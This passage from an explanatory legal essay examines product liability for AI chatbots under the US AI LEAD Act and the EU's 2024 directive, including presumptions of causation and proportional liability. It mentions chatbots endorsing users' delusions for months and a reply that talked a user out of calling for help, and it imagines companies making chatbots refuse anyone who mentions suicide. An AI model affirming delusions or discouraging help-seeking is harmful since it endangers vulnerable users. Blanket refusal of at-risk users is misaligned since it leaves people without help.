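Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds. The classification would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that the defect caused their harm.

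Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that another Senate bill, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Neither bill appears to have become law as of early December 2026. Congress could also make these suits harder. Rinkerman notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal framework that would override state AI laws the administration considers cumbersome. Depending on its wording, such a law could displace SB 243 and AB 316.

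### The European Union's new directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the European Union's product liability rules of 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so it will not govern the conversations in the current American suits. Its preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly released, even if the change is a software update. A major new version of an existing chatbot could therefore come under the directive.

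The directive expressly counts software as a product. It also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health," which would include a psychotic episode but probably not ordinary sadness. However, the preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could compare its chatbot's replies to that advice. A user could answer that the defect is in the software, which affirms delusions whatever their subject.

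Article 10 starts with the usual rule that the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Several provisions then make this easier.

Under Article 9, a person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs are used to this kind of discovery, but many European countries allow much less. If the company doesn't comply with the order, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

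Unlike these presumptions, another one in Article 10 establishes causation. Once a claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect." According to the preamble, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. For example, if a car's brakes are defective and it runs into a wall, the driver does not have to prove that the brakes caused the crash.

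Suppose a woman in France is hospitalized believing that her neighbors are poisoning her, after a chatbot agreed with her for months. She proves that the chatbot's tendency to endorse delusions is a defect, and she presents studies and case reports in which users' delusions worsened after such replies. In an American court, this evidence would support only general causation, and she would still need an expert to testify about her own case. Under the directive, if the court finds that worsened delusions are typical of the defect, it must presume that the defect worsened hers.

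The company can rebut the presumption with evidence about her. Her medical records might show that the delusion was just as severe before she used the chatbot, or her chat log might show that the chatbot repeatedly challenged it. The company could also try to prevent the presumption from arising, with a population study that found no more psychosis among similar users who received such replies. Merely mentioning other possible causes should not be enough, because a presumption that could be defeated that way would be of little use.

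The directive does not define "typically." If a defect causes only one in three of the illnesses among exposed patients, the doubling rule would defeat a plaintiff with no other evidence, but a European court might call the harm typical and presume causation in every case. The patients could not show which of them the defect had made ill, and the company could seldom show it either. When the cause is uncertain in this way, the presumption shifts the loss from the patients to the company.

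Even if a claimant cannot show that the harm is typical, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both when scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she cannot fully prove is at least likely. This significantly eases the claimant's burden in Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be almost certain of a fact. It would help less in the United States, where a claimant ordinarily has to prove only that a fact is more likely than not.

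European courts were moving in this direction under the old rules. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer causation from specific and consistent evidence, such as the short interval and the absence of a family history, but not to presume it automatically from a fixed list of such facts. Critics worried that judges would find causation where scientists could not. The same worry applies to the new directive if courts treat a few chatbot case reports as proof of what is typical.

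### The case for proportional liability

Under the doubling rule and the European presumption, a plaintiff recovers either full damages or nothing. Under proportional liability, a company pays each injured person's damages multiplied by the probability that its product caused the injury. Plaintiffs still have to prove general causation, because without it the court has no reliable probability to use.

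The table shows the difference for 300 people who died after exposure to a defect, assuming that each family's loss is $1 million and that no known facts distinguish one user from another. The probability of causation comes from the formula based on relative risk.

| Relative risk | Deaths the defect caused | Company pays under the ordinary rule | Company pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
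| 1.5 | 100 | Nothing | $100 million |
| 3 | 200 | $300 million | $200 million |

Under proportional liability, the company pays for exactly the harm it did. David Rosenberg, a law professor at Harvard, made this argument for mass exposure cases in 1984. A company has little financial reason to prevent 100 deaths if it expects to pay nothing for them, but if it expects to pay $100 million, it should be willing to spend up to that much on a safer design.

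American courts already do something similar in a few situations. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, but Washington's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Many states now compensate patients for such a lost chance. California's appeals courts have refused to, so the family of Nora, the hypothetical user who had a 49 percent chance of being saved, would recover nothing there, while under proportional liability it would receive 49 percent of its damages.

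California adopted a form of proportional payment in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), for women who could not tell which company had made the drug DES that their mothers took. Each company paid according to its share of the market. But the women still had to prove that DES had caused their cancer, so the decision does not help someone who cannot tell whether a chatbot or depression caused a death.

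### Objections about deterrence, fairness and cost

The deterrence argument depends on an accurate probability. The American survey of AI use and depression gives a probability of causation of about 17 percent for daily users. If the association existed only because depressed people seek out chatbots, a company would pay that share of every depressed daily user's damages without having harmed any of them. The doubling rule at least screens out weak associations, which confounding produces most easily.

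A company might also avoid risky users instead of making its chatbot safer. If it must pay for deaths the chatbot causes, but preventing other deaths doesn't reduce what it owes, its cheapest option may be to have the chatbot refuse to talk to anyone who mentions suicide. That would protect some people but leave others without help. Courts could reduce this problem by making the company pay only for deaths that a feasible safer design would have avoided, as design defect law already tries to do.

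Many people also find it unfair to pay someone whom the defendant probably did not injure. In the first row of the table, 100 families lost a relative because of the defect and receive only a third of their damages, while the other 200 receive the same amount for deaths the defect did not cause. This is easiest to defend when nobody can tell the two groups apart. Chatbot cases often include evidence that distinguishes them, since one user's log may include a reply that persuaded him not to call for help and another's may contain only requests for recipes. Paying both families at the average rate would ignore the best evidence available.

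A court could instead estimate a separate probability of causation for each user. Experts would then have to argue over whether a chance was 30 or 40 percent, which is harder to judge than whether it was above 50. The court would also have to reduce the awards of plaintiffs above 50 percent, because if they still collected in full while everyone below collected a share, companies would pay for more harm than they caused.

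Proportional liability would also give many more people a reason to sue. A user with $20,000 in damages and a 17 percent probability of causation would be owed $3,400, less than an expert would charge to testify. A fund with a fixed payment schedule could handle small claims more cheaply than trials. Courts could also set a minimum probability, such as 20 percent, but then a company whose product raised the risk by a fifth (a 17 percent probability of causation) would again pay nothing, however many people it had harmed.
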